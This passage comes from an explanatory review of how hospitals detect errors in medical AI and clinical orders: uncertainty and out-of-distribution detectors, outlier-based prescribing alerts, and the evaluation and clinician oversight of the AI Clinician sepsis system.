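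Pairwise Dice caught 16 of the 18 failures. A new version, which measures the share of the outlines' surfaces that lie within 2 millimetres of each other, caught all 18. This may be because large organs can have a high Dice score despite errors at the edge, but a difference of two scans could also be chance. The new version also flagged about 68 good outlines, so its flag precision was about 21%. Softmax confidence caught nine failures. Bennett and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis distance, so their study doesn't show whether it would have done worse.

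Setting the thresholds required a separate set of 400 scans, in which a radiologist had found 52 failures. A better program fails less often, so someone has to check more scans to find enough failures, and may have to start again when the program is updated. By contrast, a hospital can set a threshold for the Mahalanobis distance without knowing which outlines are bad, but it then controls only the share of ordinary scans flagged, not the share of errors caught.

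*IMPACT-Seg* (2026) reports similar results for CT and MRI scans from outside sources. Disagreement between five networks detected bad outlines with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, and reviewing the most uncertain fifth of the structures caught 75% or 81% of failures, depending on the type of network. These figures exclude structures that the program missed entirely (75 with one type of network and 88 with the other), because uncertainty can't be measured where there is no outline. A hospital could catch some of these omissions with a simple rule, for example that every abdominal scan should contain a liver, but no such rule works for lesions, because healthy patients don't have them.

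The amount of review can also be a problem. In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), uncertainty thresholds excluded 26% to 35% of the outlines of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. Whether the software still saves time depends on how long it takes to check and correct a flagged outline compared with drawing one by hand.

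These studies are hard to compare because they define failure differently. *IMPACT-Seg* counts a Dice score below 0.7 as a failure, while *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) uses 0.5. A detector that flags an outline with a score of 0.6 would be catching an error in the first study but raising a false alarm in the second.

### When every scan looks ordinary

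A detector that looks at one scan at a time can also miss a change in the mix of patients. Suppose a program outlines 5% of most patients' scans badly, but 20% of scans from a group that made up a tenth of its training data. If a new clinic raises this group's share of patients to half, the overall error rate rises from 6.5% to 12.5%.

There may be nothing unusual about any of the new scans, because the training data already included similar ones. If the detector flags 5% of ordinary scans from each group, it will still flag 5% after the clinic opens. A drift test on the whole population could detect the new mix, but the hospital would have to measure errors separately for each group to find out that one was getting worse care.

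The evidence that detectors overlook such groups comes from patient records rather than scans. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detectors on two intensive-care databases, eICU (54,826 patients) and MIMIC-IV (18,180 patients). Seven modelled the records directly, and the other 17 used the outputs or internal features of networks that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data.

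In one test, the training data contained only patients over 70, and the detectors had to detect younger ones. The best AUROC was 0.52 in eICU and 0.57 in MIMIC-IV, barely better than guessing. When the training data contained only white patients, the best AUROC for detecting non-white patients was 0.61. These groups were absent from the training data, and a group that was only rare in it, like the one in the example, would probably be even harder to detect.

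Low scores like these don't always mean the detector failed. If younger and older patients have similar measurements, there may be little to detect, and the predictions may be equally good for both groups, though the study did not measure this. But the same measurements may also mean something different for younger patients, which is called concept shift, and measuring distance from the training data can't reveal it.

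### How far the method works for patient records

Detectors did much better with records from a different source. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained on one database and tested on the other, the best AUROC was at least 0.998 in both directions. Records from different hospitals are easy to tell apart because they differ in many ways. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (2026) compared three intensive-care databases and found that, between any two, 37% to 60% of 48 regularly measured variables had clearly different distributions. As with the lung scans, though, a detector that flags almost every patient from a new hospital doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

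Softmax confidence could be worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar patients. For a simple network trained on MIMIC-IV, the AUROC of softmax confidence for detecting eICU patients was 0.13, which means that the network was usually more confident about those patients. The researchers also multiplied one value in each record by 10, 100 or 1,000, as a misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit might. In eICU, the AUROC of softmax confidence for the simple network fell from 0.41 to 0.27 and then to 0.14, so larger mistakes made the network more confident. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the features of a more complex network, rose from 0.74 to 0.89 and then to 0.91.

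This happens because the logits in such networks can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, which pushes the largest probability towards 1. A transformer network had this problem to a lesser degree. The Mahalanobis distance also grows as the input moves away, but a larger distance counts as evidence that the record is unusual.

*Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, includes this comparison and also examines predictions for unusual records. Predictions were less accurate for out-of-distribution patients in two applications, predicting falls and comparing the quality of intensive-care units. Comparisons of intensive-care units typically set a unit's actual deaths against the number a model predicts, so a unit with many unusual patients could look better or worse than it is.

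*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses each new patient's distance from the data used to develop a model to interpret the model's results at a new hospital. The researchers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it, on the development data. They use it to measure the distance without the new hospital needing to see the original records. They tested this on data from the Netherlands Heart Registration.

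Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% at a new hospital. If it is still 90% for patients similar to those in the development data and much lower for the rest, the hospital could use the model for the first group and leave the others to its doctors. If it is 80% for both groups, flagging the unfamiliar patients would not restore the accuracy, because they are not the main problem. The cause might be, for example, that the hospital records deaths differently or that its treatments have changed what the same measurements predict.

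## Unusual orders in intensive care and prescribing

Measuring how far a patient is from the training data can identify someone with a rare disease, but it doesn't show whether the doctor ordered the right drug. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh built detectors that look for unusual decisions instead of unusual patients. Their paper *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting* calls the approach conditional outlier detection because it looks for decisions that are rare among patients with the same or a similar condition. The researchers hypothesize that these decisions are medical errors often enough to justify an alert.

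### A common dose for the wrong patient

The blood thinner enoxaparin leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. Doctors often give it twice a day to treat a clot. In a patient with failing kidneys it can build up and cause bleeding, so they usually give it once a day. Suppose a hospital has treated 2,000 patients with it:

| Past patients | Twice a day | Once a day |
|---|---|---|
| Working kidneys (1,900) | 1,805 (95%) | 95 (5%) |
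| Failing kidneys (100) | 4 (4%) | 96 (96%) |
| All (2,000) | 1,809 (90%) | 191 (10%) |

A doctor now orders enoxaparin twice a day for a patient with failing kidneys. If x is the patient's condition and y is the doctor's action, then

anomaly score = 1 − P(y | x)

The order would score only 0.10 if the program ignored kidney function, because 90% of all patients received the drug twice a day. Among patients with failing kidneys, only 4% did, so the order scores 0.96. The safer order, once a day, would score 0.90 if the program ignored kidney function and 0.04 if it didn't. A program that used only each dose's frequency among all patients would therefore flag the safer order and pass the dangerous one.

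### From a patient's record to an alert

Real patients differ in much more than their kidneys, so a program can't just count identical patients. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2013) used the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients at a teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area. A program took a snapshot of each record at 8 a.m. every day and converted it into 9,282 numbers, such as the latest platelet count, the lowest count so far and the time since the first order for a drug. The team then built models for 335 laboratory tests and 407 drugs to predict whether the patient would get each one in the next 24 hours.

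Each model was a support vector machine, which finds a weighted sum of the numbers that best separates patients who got the drug from those who didn't. The program converted this sum to a probability by looking up how often past patients with similar sums had received the drug. These models predicted only whether a patient would get a drug, so the enoxaparin example would need an additional model for the dose.

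The program looked for missing tests, missing drugs and drugs that doctors had continued unexpectedly. It scored each decision twice, once against the patient's condition on the previous morning and once against the current one, and used the lower score. Suppose a patient's potassium was low yesterday and nobody ordered a supplement, and that omission scores 0.9. If the potassium is normal this morning, the same omission might score 0.2, and no alert appears. Using the lower score avoids alerts about problems that have gone away, but it can delay a warning by up to a day.

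The team kept only the 706 of 1,149 models that had an AUROC of at least 0.68. For the other 39%, the program could not raise an alert whatever the doctors did.

### How physicians judged 222 alerts

Hauskrecht and colleagues trained the models on patients from 2002 to 2004 and applied them to patients from 2005 and 2006. They picked 222 of the 4,870 candidate alerts and gave each one to three physicians from a panel of 15. At least two of the three considered the alert useful in 121 cases (55%), and at least two would have acted on it in 114 (51%).

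The share of useful alerts rose from 25% among those with the lowest scores to two-thirds among those with scores of 0.8 or more. The results also depended on the type of alert:

| Type of alert | Useful, score below 0.8 | Useful, score 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory test | 16 of 31 (52%) | 51 of 70 (73%) |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 22 of 47 (47%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Missing drug | 17 of 45 (38%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
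| All | 55 of 123 (45%) | 66 of 99 (67%) |

Alerts for stronger outliers were more often useful in every row, but most of them concerned missing laboratory tests, a type of alert that the physicians tended to find more useful regardless of strength. If the strong alerts had included the same mix of types as the weaker ones, about 57% would have been useful instead of 67%. Roughly half of the apparent benefit of a high score therefore came from the mix of alert types. This estimate is rough because the groups are small, especially for missing drugs.

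Staff on a ward that received all 4,870 alerts would probably find fewer than 55% useful, because the team deliberately chose more of the high-scoring alerts for review. The physicians also often disagreed about which alerts were useful. Pairs of reviewers gave the same answer for 59% to 80% of alerts, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.18 to 0.60.

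### Why many of the alerts were wrong

One of the useful alerts concerned a patient who had taken levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before surgery. The hospital had ordered a week's supply, the patient stayed longer than expected, and nobody renewed the order. Nearly all similar patients would have continued the drug, so its absence stood out.

Another alert recommended continuing heparin, a blood thinner, two days after heart surgery. Most such patients would get it, but surgeons had taken this patient back to the operating theatre because of persistent bleeding. Only the written progress notes mentioned this, and the program did not read them.

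A third alert recommended stopping warfarin, another blood thinner, because a test showed that the patient's blood was clotting slowly. However, the patient had a new mechanical heart valve, which requires slower clotting than usual. The doctors were switching the patient from heparin to warfarin, a sequence the program could not track.

Other false alerts arose because each model assessed one drug or test by itself. If a doctor replaced a common drug with a good but less common alternative, the model for the common drug could flag its omission. Drug interactions and links between tests that doctors order as a panel caused similar mistakes. Models that assess several orders together could avoid some of these alerts, but they would still need information about the bleeding from the notes.

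### Alert fatigue and a fixed budget

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts, including important ones, after seeing too many irrelevant ones. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. Between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides were appropriate. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are poor, that clinicians are ignoring good ones, or both.

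Hauskrecht and colleagues compare their results favourably with override rates of 49% to 96% in earlier studies of drug alerts. The comparison gives their method an advantage because their reviewers judged stored cases away from the ward. A busy doctor might override an alert that they would call useful when reviewing it at a desk.

Suppose a loose threshold produces 60 alerts a day, of which 12 are valid, while a strict one produces ten, of which six are valid. If doctors read every alert carefully, the loose threshold is better. But if having 60 alerts means they properly consider only one in five, they will act on two or three of the 12 valid ones. They would do better with the strict threshold as long as they properly considered at least half of its ten alerts.

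The Pittsburgh group tried a fixed budget in intensive care. In *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, a short analysis of 24,658 intensive-care stays, they set the threshold for each drug or test A so that

alert rate for A = α × usual order rate for A

With α at 0.05, the program raises roughly one alert about missing aspirin for every 20 aspirin orders. Without such a rule, a few drugs or tests with high anomaly scores could produce most of the alerts. Sixteen physicians evaluated 400 alerts, and 52% of those raised at this setting were valid (44% for missing drugs and 66% for missing tests). The researchers estimated that their stronger models would raise 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day, or 11 to 19 a day in a unit with 20 patients.

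Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2016), in *Outlier-based detection of unusual patient-management actions*, reported a fuller evaluation with the same number of admissions. They trained the models on 16,500 cases and applied them to the other 8,158. Eighteen intensive-care clinicians then assessed 240 alerts. The share they judged valid ranged from 44% to 71%, and it was higher when the program raised fewer alerts. The range was 31% to 61% for drug orders and 44% to 75% for laboratory tests.

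Reviewing a fixed number of orders each day makes the workload predictable, but it can also hide a rise in errors. If a hospital always sends its reviewers the day's ten highest-scoring orders, they will get ten even if the number of errors doubles. To detect the rise, the hospital would also need to track how many orders exceed a fixed score each day.

### Testing the alerts on live patients

The Pittsburgh researchers are now testing outlier alerts in two intensive-care units. According to Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation*, a listing based on the trial's registry entry, an intensive-care clinician reviews each alert alongside the patient's record. If the alert seems relevant, the reviewer contacts a doctor, pharmacist or other clinician treating the patient, who decides what to do. The researchers plan to include 3,000 patients.

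Syfrah (2025), another trial-listing site, reports that an average of 30 alerts are reviewed per unit each day and about five are passed on. If these figures are right, the first reviewer withholds about five in six alerts, whereas physicians in the earlier studies rejected roughly half. However, a reviewer may also withhold a valid alert, for example because the treating team has already dealt with the problem.

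The trial started in June 2025 and is due to finish in June 2027. It has a stepped-wedge design, in which groups switch at different times from hidden alerts, which the researchers record but don't reveal, to alerts that the treating clinicians see. The hidden alerts provide a baseline, because doctors correct many orders without prompting. If doctors corrected 40% of orders with visible alerts and 25% of orders with hidden ones, seeing the alerts would account for only 15 percentage points. The main outcome is whether clinicians act, so a positive result would not by itself show that patients do better.

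### Accurate, valid and acted on

An alert is accurate if the information behind it is correct and the order is unusual for such a patient. It is clinically valid if someone who knows the whole case agrees that the order needs attention. It changes an order if the doctor acts differently because of it. The heparin alert was accurate, because the patient had no heparin and most similar patients would have, but it was not clinically valid. Even a valid alert may change nothing if the doctor dismisses it unread.

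Reports on commercial prescription checkers are hard to compare because they use different measures. Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, describe MedAware, from an Israeli company of the same name, as the first commercial system to use machine learning to prevent prescription errors. They cite a study by Segal and colleagues in which MedAware analysed 78,017 prescriptions and raised 282 alerts (0.4%). Doctors stopped or changed 135 prescriptions, equal to 48% of the alerts. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many prescriptions they would have changed anyway. It also didn't explain how the machine learning worked, which Nagata and colleagues say was probably for commercial reasons.

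*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) compares MedAware with the older rule-based system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It reports that MedAware raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts. Those alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is probably per alert. If so, the older system's alerts still led to about 12 times as many changes in total, because there were so many more of them. Some of those changes may have prevented harm that MedAware would have missed.

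Sheba has an interest in the result because it is MedAware's partner, employs one of the paper's authors, and founded Future of Health, the organisation whose members supplied the case studies. The paper also mentions a study of MedAware outside Israel, at two academic medical centres in Boston.

MedGuard, developed by AESOP Technology in Taiwan, checks whether each drug has a matching diagnosis. It uses a table of common pairings that the developers derived from 1.3 billion prescriptions in Taiwan's national insurance database. If a doctor prescribes azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system, to a patient whose only diagnoses are diabetes and insomnia, MedGuard raises an alert and may suggest a diagnosis that would explain the drug.

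Liu and colleagues followed 44 physicians who used MedGuard at a hospital in Taichung in 2023. MedGuard checked 438,558 prescriptions and raised alerts on 10,006 of them (2.28%). The physicians accepted at least one recommendation for 5,658 of the flagged prescriptions (56.55%). AESOP is among the authors' affiliations.

Physicians often accepted a recommendation by completing the record instead of changing the treatment. For amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, they accepted 92 of 146 recommendations, each time by adding a diagnosis of high blood pressure. The alerts were probably accurate, because the diagnosis was missing, but the drug was probably right too. A fuller record could prevent false alerts later, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure how many patients MedGuard kept from getting the wrong drug.

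The monthly acceptance rate fell from 72% to 51% during the year and then levelled off. Alert fatigue could explain this, but so could changes in who was using the system. Only 17 physicians used MedGuard at first, and several departments joined later. Acceptance ranged from 96.59% in ophthalmology to zero in rheumatology, so adding departments could change the average even if no physician became less attentive.

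### When unusual care is right and usual care is wrong

The results from Pittsburgh support a weak version of the hypothesis, that the strongest outliers are worth a second look, but they do not show that unusual orders are usually mistakes. Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach*, acknowledge that unusual care may be intended and justified. A specialist in rare diseases will routinely prescribe unusual drugs, and so may a doctor who adopts a new guideline before colleagues do.

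In haematology and oncology, MedGuard raised alerts on 4.85% of prescriptions, about twice its overall rate, but physicians accepted only 10.94% of those alerts. They accepted 11.68% of alerts for dexamethasone, a steroid with many uses. A list of common pairings is likely to be a poor guide to drugs that doctors use for many different conditions, although some of the rejected alerts may have been correct.

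The opposite problem is harder to notice. Suppose that 70 of the 100 enoxaparin patients with failing kidneys had received the drug twice a day because the hospital's doctors habitually overlooked the risk. The dangerous order would then score 0.30 and the safer one 0.70. The program would be more likely to flag the safer order, and more data from the same hospital would not correct this. A written rule about kidney function would catch the doctors' error, which is one reason to use outlier detection alongside rules rather than as a replacement for them.

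A detector can also miss an error because it lacks the relevant information. Nagata and colleagues trained a detector on the age, weight and daily dose of past patients for each of 21 drugs. It flagged 27 of 31 dosing errors that pharmacists at their hospital in Japan had corrected. One was a 40 mg dose of furosemide, a drug that makes the body lose water, for a baby weighing 460 grams. But the detector did not use kidney function, so it could not detect when a normal dose was too high for someone with failing kidneys. Pharmacists had already found all 31 errors, so the 87% catch rate may not apply to errors they missed.

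In a larger test, Nagata and colleagues created artificial overdoses by doubling the maximum dose. The detector caught 96.4% of them with a precision of 98.6%, but half of the test prescriptions were overdoses. These figures imply that it flagged about 1.4% of the normal prescriptions. If only one prescription in 1,000 were an overdose, about one flag in 15 would be correct. Pharmacists found errors in between 0.01% and 0.44% of prescriptions for the 21 drugs.

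Few researchers have measured how many errors outlier detectors miss. In *Machine learning for medication error detection*, Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that detectors trained without labelled errors often had a precision above 75%, but that nobody had systematically evaluated the share of errors they caught. An early exception from Pittsburgh, *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains* (2007), tested a detector on decisions about whether to admit patients with pneumonia to hospital. The detector had a precision of 50% and caught 53% of the unusual decisions it was meant to find.

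### Checking orders that an AI proposes

Nobody appears to have published a test of these detectors on orders proposed by an AI. The studies that Hêche and colleagues reviewed mostly concern mistakes in prescribing or giving drugs, and the only one to use a language model applied it to written clinical scenarios. A hospital could run an AI's proposed orders through an existing detector, but it could not tell from the Pittsburgh results how well the detector would work.

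The detector would need to check the dose and respond before the patient received the drug. It would also need information that the AI lacked. If a patient's kidney test is missing from the record, the AI and the detector might both treat the kidneys as normal, and the detector would then miss the AI's mistake.

Past decisions can also be the wrong standard. An AI that imitates the hospital's doctors will produce few unusual orders, even where those doctors are often wrong. If developers build an AI to improve on usual practice, the detector will flag many of the AI's orders that differ from the doctors' orders, whether the AI's are better or worse. Reviewers would have to judge these orders on clinical evidence.

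Retraining the detector on orders that an AI proposed can also stop it from flagging the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI wrongly recommends enoxaparin twice a day for patients with failing kidneys, and doctors accept this for 60 of the next 100 such patients. If the hospital adds these patients to the original 100, the dangerous order will have gone to 64 of 200, and its anomaly score will fall from 0.96 to 0.68. With an alert threshold of 0.8, the detector would stop flagging it. The hospital could prevent this by keeping AI-proposed orders out of the reference data, but if the AI eventually proposed most orders, few recent ones would be left for comparison.

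## The AI Clinician: when the machine proposes an unusual dose

Unlike the Pittsburgh detectors, which check doctors' orders, the AI Clinician recommends treatment. Every four hours, this research prototype from Imperial College London proposes doses of fluid and vasopressors for a patient with sepsis. Doctors have rarely given some of these doses to similar patients, and the researchers could use only old records to estimate whether the doses would save lives.

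Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that organs fail. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 mmHg. They give intravenous fluid until the patient stops improving, then add vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. Too much of either treatment can cause harm, and doctors still disagree about the right balance.

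### How the program chooses a dose

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) introduced the system. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the best long-term results. Such programs usually learn by trial and error, which would be unethical with patients, so this one learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston:

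1. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour periods and described each period with 48 variables, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and age.
2. A clustering program sorted the periods into 750 groups of similar ones, called states.
3. The researchers divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, from none to very high, which made 25 combinations.
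4. The program counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each combination. It left out any move that happened fewer than five times.
5. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned 100 points, and one who died lost 100. For each state, the program chose the combination with the highest expected score.

The expected score, or value, of a dose is

value = sum, over all next states, of P(next state | state, dose) × (reward + 0.99 × value of the next state)

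The value of the next state assumes that the patient gets the best available dose from then on, and the 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. If a dose led directly to survival for 90% of patients and to death for 10%, its value would be 90 − 10 = 80.

The team built 500 versions, picked the best and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other intensive-care units. The AI's recommendations had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The AI recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%.

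Without the small discount for later rewards, those two scores correspond to mortality rates of about 8% and 22%. Preventing more than half of deaths through better dosing would be extraordinary, especially since the paper notes that 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed.

The researchers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI's. This is fairly weak evidence, because doctors may be more likely to give unusual doses to patients who are already getting worse. The comparison also averaged the difference in dose over the whole stay. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues pointed out in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little therefore counted as a match.

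### Why rare doses have little evidence behind them

Suppose 1,000 past patients were in the same state, and doctors gave 2% of them the dose the AI now recommends. Only 20 outcomes are direct evidence about that dose. If four of the 20 patients died, the observed mortality is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. If the other 980 patients also had a mortality of 20%, their interval would be only 17.5% to 22.5%. The recommended dose could therefore be far better or far worse than usual care.

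Choosing the dose with the best results makes the problem worse. Suppose doctors gave ten rare doses to 20 patients each, and the true mortality with every dose is 20%. There is about an even chance that, for at least one dose, no more than one of the 20 patients died, an apparent mortality of 5% or less. A program looking for the best dose would pick that dose.

Leaving out the rarest doses gave the AI Clinician some protection against this. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. An even split among the 25 dose combinations would give each one 4%, so a dose chosen 5% of the time isn't extremely rare. But an average state contained roughly 260 four-hour periods of training data, so doctors would have used such a dose in only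 about 13 of them.

A patient's survival also depends on the whole sequence of doses. If each of ten successive choices matches the AI's recommendation half the time, independently of the others, only about one record in 1,000, or (1/2)¹⁰, will match all ten recommendations.

To estimate the AI's value, the researchers used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to records in which doctors happened to do what the AI would have done:

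weight of a record = product, over all steps, of (AI's probability of the dose given / doctors' probability of that dose)

estimated value = sum of (weight × outcome) / sum of the weights

If the AI always chose the same dose in a given state, one recorded dose that differed from its choice would reduce that record's weight to zero. The researchers therefore treated the AI as choosing its recommended dose 99% of the time and one of the other 24 dose combinations the remaining 1%.

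Suppose that at each step doctors choose the recommended dose half the time and each of two other doses a quarter of the time. A match multiplies the weight by 0.99 / 0.5, or 1.98, while a mismatch multiplies it by about 0.0017. A record with ten matches has a weight of 926, and one with nine matches and a mismatch has a weight of about 0.8. If one of 1,000 records matches at all ten steps, it will have about 99% of the total weight, and the AI's score will depend almost entirely on whether that patient lived.

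The actual test used many more records, and patients on steady treatment probably match the AI more often than this. Still, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that the effective sample size depends on which recommendations researchers are testing.

### The dispute over the evaluation

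In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that, in most of the 500 versions in the 2018 results, a policy of giving no fluid or vasopressors to anyone scored higher than the doctors did. They concluded that the evaluation favoured easy patients. If doctors gave high doses to a dying patient and the AI would have done something else, the death counted against the doctors but hardly at all against the AI.

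Komorowski and colleagues reply that the no-drug policy scored well because its evaluation used only patients who had received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They deny that the AI benefited in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. This is a good answer to the claim that the AI merely learned to leave patients alone. However, the AI's score comes mainly from patients for whom it agreed with the doctors, and those patients may not be typical. They accept that "little inference can be drawn" where the AI and the doctors differ, yet the AI could do better than the doctors only in those cases.

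The four-hour periods are another point of dispute. A patient's blood pressure can fall sharply, and a vasopressor can restore it, within a single period. The average might then look normal, and the program could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agree that four hours is coarse but say it was a compromise given the available data.

Jeter and colleagues also object that the AI is rewarded only for survival and not for keeping blood pressure up. The developers defend this choice by citing trials in which treatments improved short-term measurements but worsened survival. Their case is strong, although a reward that arrives only at the end makes it harder for the AI to learn which of many doses helped.

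The critics could not get the original code, so they built their own version with one-hour periods and 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment during hours when the mean pressure was below 65. Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model built on different patients, and that one patient proves little. The example shows how such a program can go wrong, but not how often the AI Clinician does.

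To support their model, the developers simulated 2.5 million patients and got a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the real data. But the simulated patients received the doses that doctors usually gave, so the close match is little evidence of how well the model predicts the effects of rare doses. The developers describe the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

### Four hazards and a penalty

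A hospital may be able to recognise a dangerous dose without knowing the best one. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with clinicians to define four hazards, two involving too little treatment and two involving too much. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. The team then counted how often doctors' doses met each definition in 984,269 data points from the Boston records.

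| Hazard (pressures in mmHg) | Data points with this condition | Doctors' doses that met the definition |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with a mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Highest vasopressor level, with a mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, with a mean arterial pressure of 55 or less and a central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
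| Highest fluid level, with a mean arterial pressure of at least 75, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid and a central venous pressure of at least 15 | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Many of these decisions were probably not mistakes. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill. Some patients were probably near the end of life, although the team had tried to exclude such patients. Doctors may also raise blood pressure deliberately after certain brain bleeds.

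For three of the hazards, the AI Clinician recommended hazardous doses less often than doctors gave them. The difference was not statistically significant for the third hazard in the table, which had by far the fewest cases. Overall, 21,489 of the doctors' doses met at least one definition of a hazardous dose, compared with 20,079 of the AI's.

The team then retrained the AI with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous dose, an amount they chose by trial and error. The number of hazardous doses fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' figure. The AI can still recommend a hazardous dose if the expected benefit outweighs the penalty. Some hazardous doses may also remain because one state contains patients with low and normal blood pressure, and the AI must recommend the same dose for all of them.

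The AI's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, while the doctors' value was 0. Festor and colleagues point out that some decrease was inevitable, because the new score subtracts the penalties. They conclude that the constraints reduced performance only slightly, but these estimates also come from old records. A score of 99.5 out of 100 would mean that almost every patient survived, which is hard to believe. The researchers did not compare the outcomes of patients who received hazardous doses with those of patients who didn't.

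### How doctors respond to the advice

The AI Clinician's developers intend doctors to make the final decision. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors each used a computer to prescribe fluid and vasopressors for 16 patients. For each patient, they saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the variables that had most influenced them.

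Seeing the AI's advice shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with cases without advice, or 85 ml when the advice came with an explanation. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted prescriptions by 70 ml, which was not statistically significant. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

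A change in dose doesn't show whether the advice helped. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a more direct measure. Experts score the treatment plans on a grid for each patient, so researchers can count how often physicians choose the best one.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested whether doctors would reject dangerous advice. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressors for a patient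 with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The 92% in the paper's abstract also includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. When the nurse argued for the opposite decision, two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted an unsafe dose.

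A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, so about 59% of those that doctors stopped were unsafe. If only 1% of all recommendations were unsafe, that share would drop to under 3%. In practice, doctors might stop fewer recommendations, both safe and unsafe, as they came to trust the system. The researchers also made the unsafe doses extreme, which they acknowledge could have made doctors seem better at stopping unsafe recommendations than they would be in real use.

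Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for nineteen of the doctors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report that these doctors fixed their gaze on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The screen showed four explanations, including the predicted change in mortality and the most influential past patients. The doctors did not look at the explanations significantly more often when the advice was unsafe, but the study was too small to rule out a difference.

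The doctors also did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient significantly more often after unsafe advice. They may have recognised the unsafe doses simply because the doses were so far from what they would have given. This works for extreme doses, but would also lead doctors to reject a good dose they had never used.

### The dilemma of a better but unusual dose

An AI that recommends better treatment than doctors usually give creates a dilemma:

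1. A recommendation can improve the choice of treatment only if it differs from what the doctor would have ordered.
2. A detector of unusual recommendations flags doses that differ from what most doctors have ordered for similar patients.
3. Old records contain few outcomes for those doses, so they can't reliably show which ones are better.
4. Doctors who review the flagged doses judge them largely by usual practice.

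If all of this is true, the flagged outputs will include both the AI's best suggestions and its worst mistakes, and the hospital will have no reliable way to tell them apart. Festor and colleagues describe a related "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which an AI's advice is better on average but occasionally worse, and doctors get no explanation to help them recognise the bad advice.

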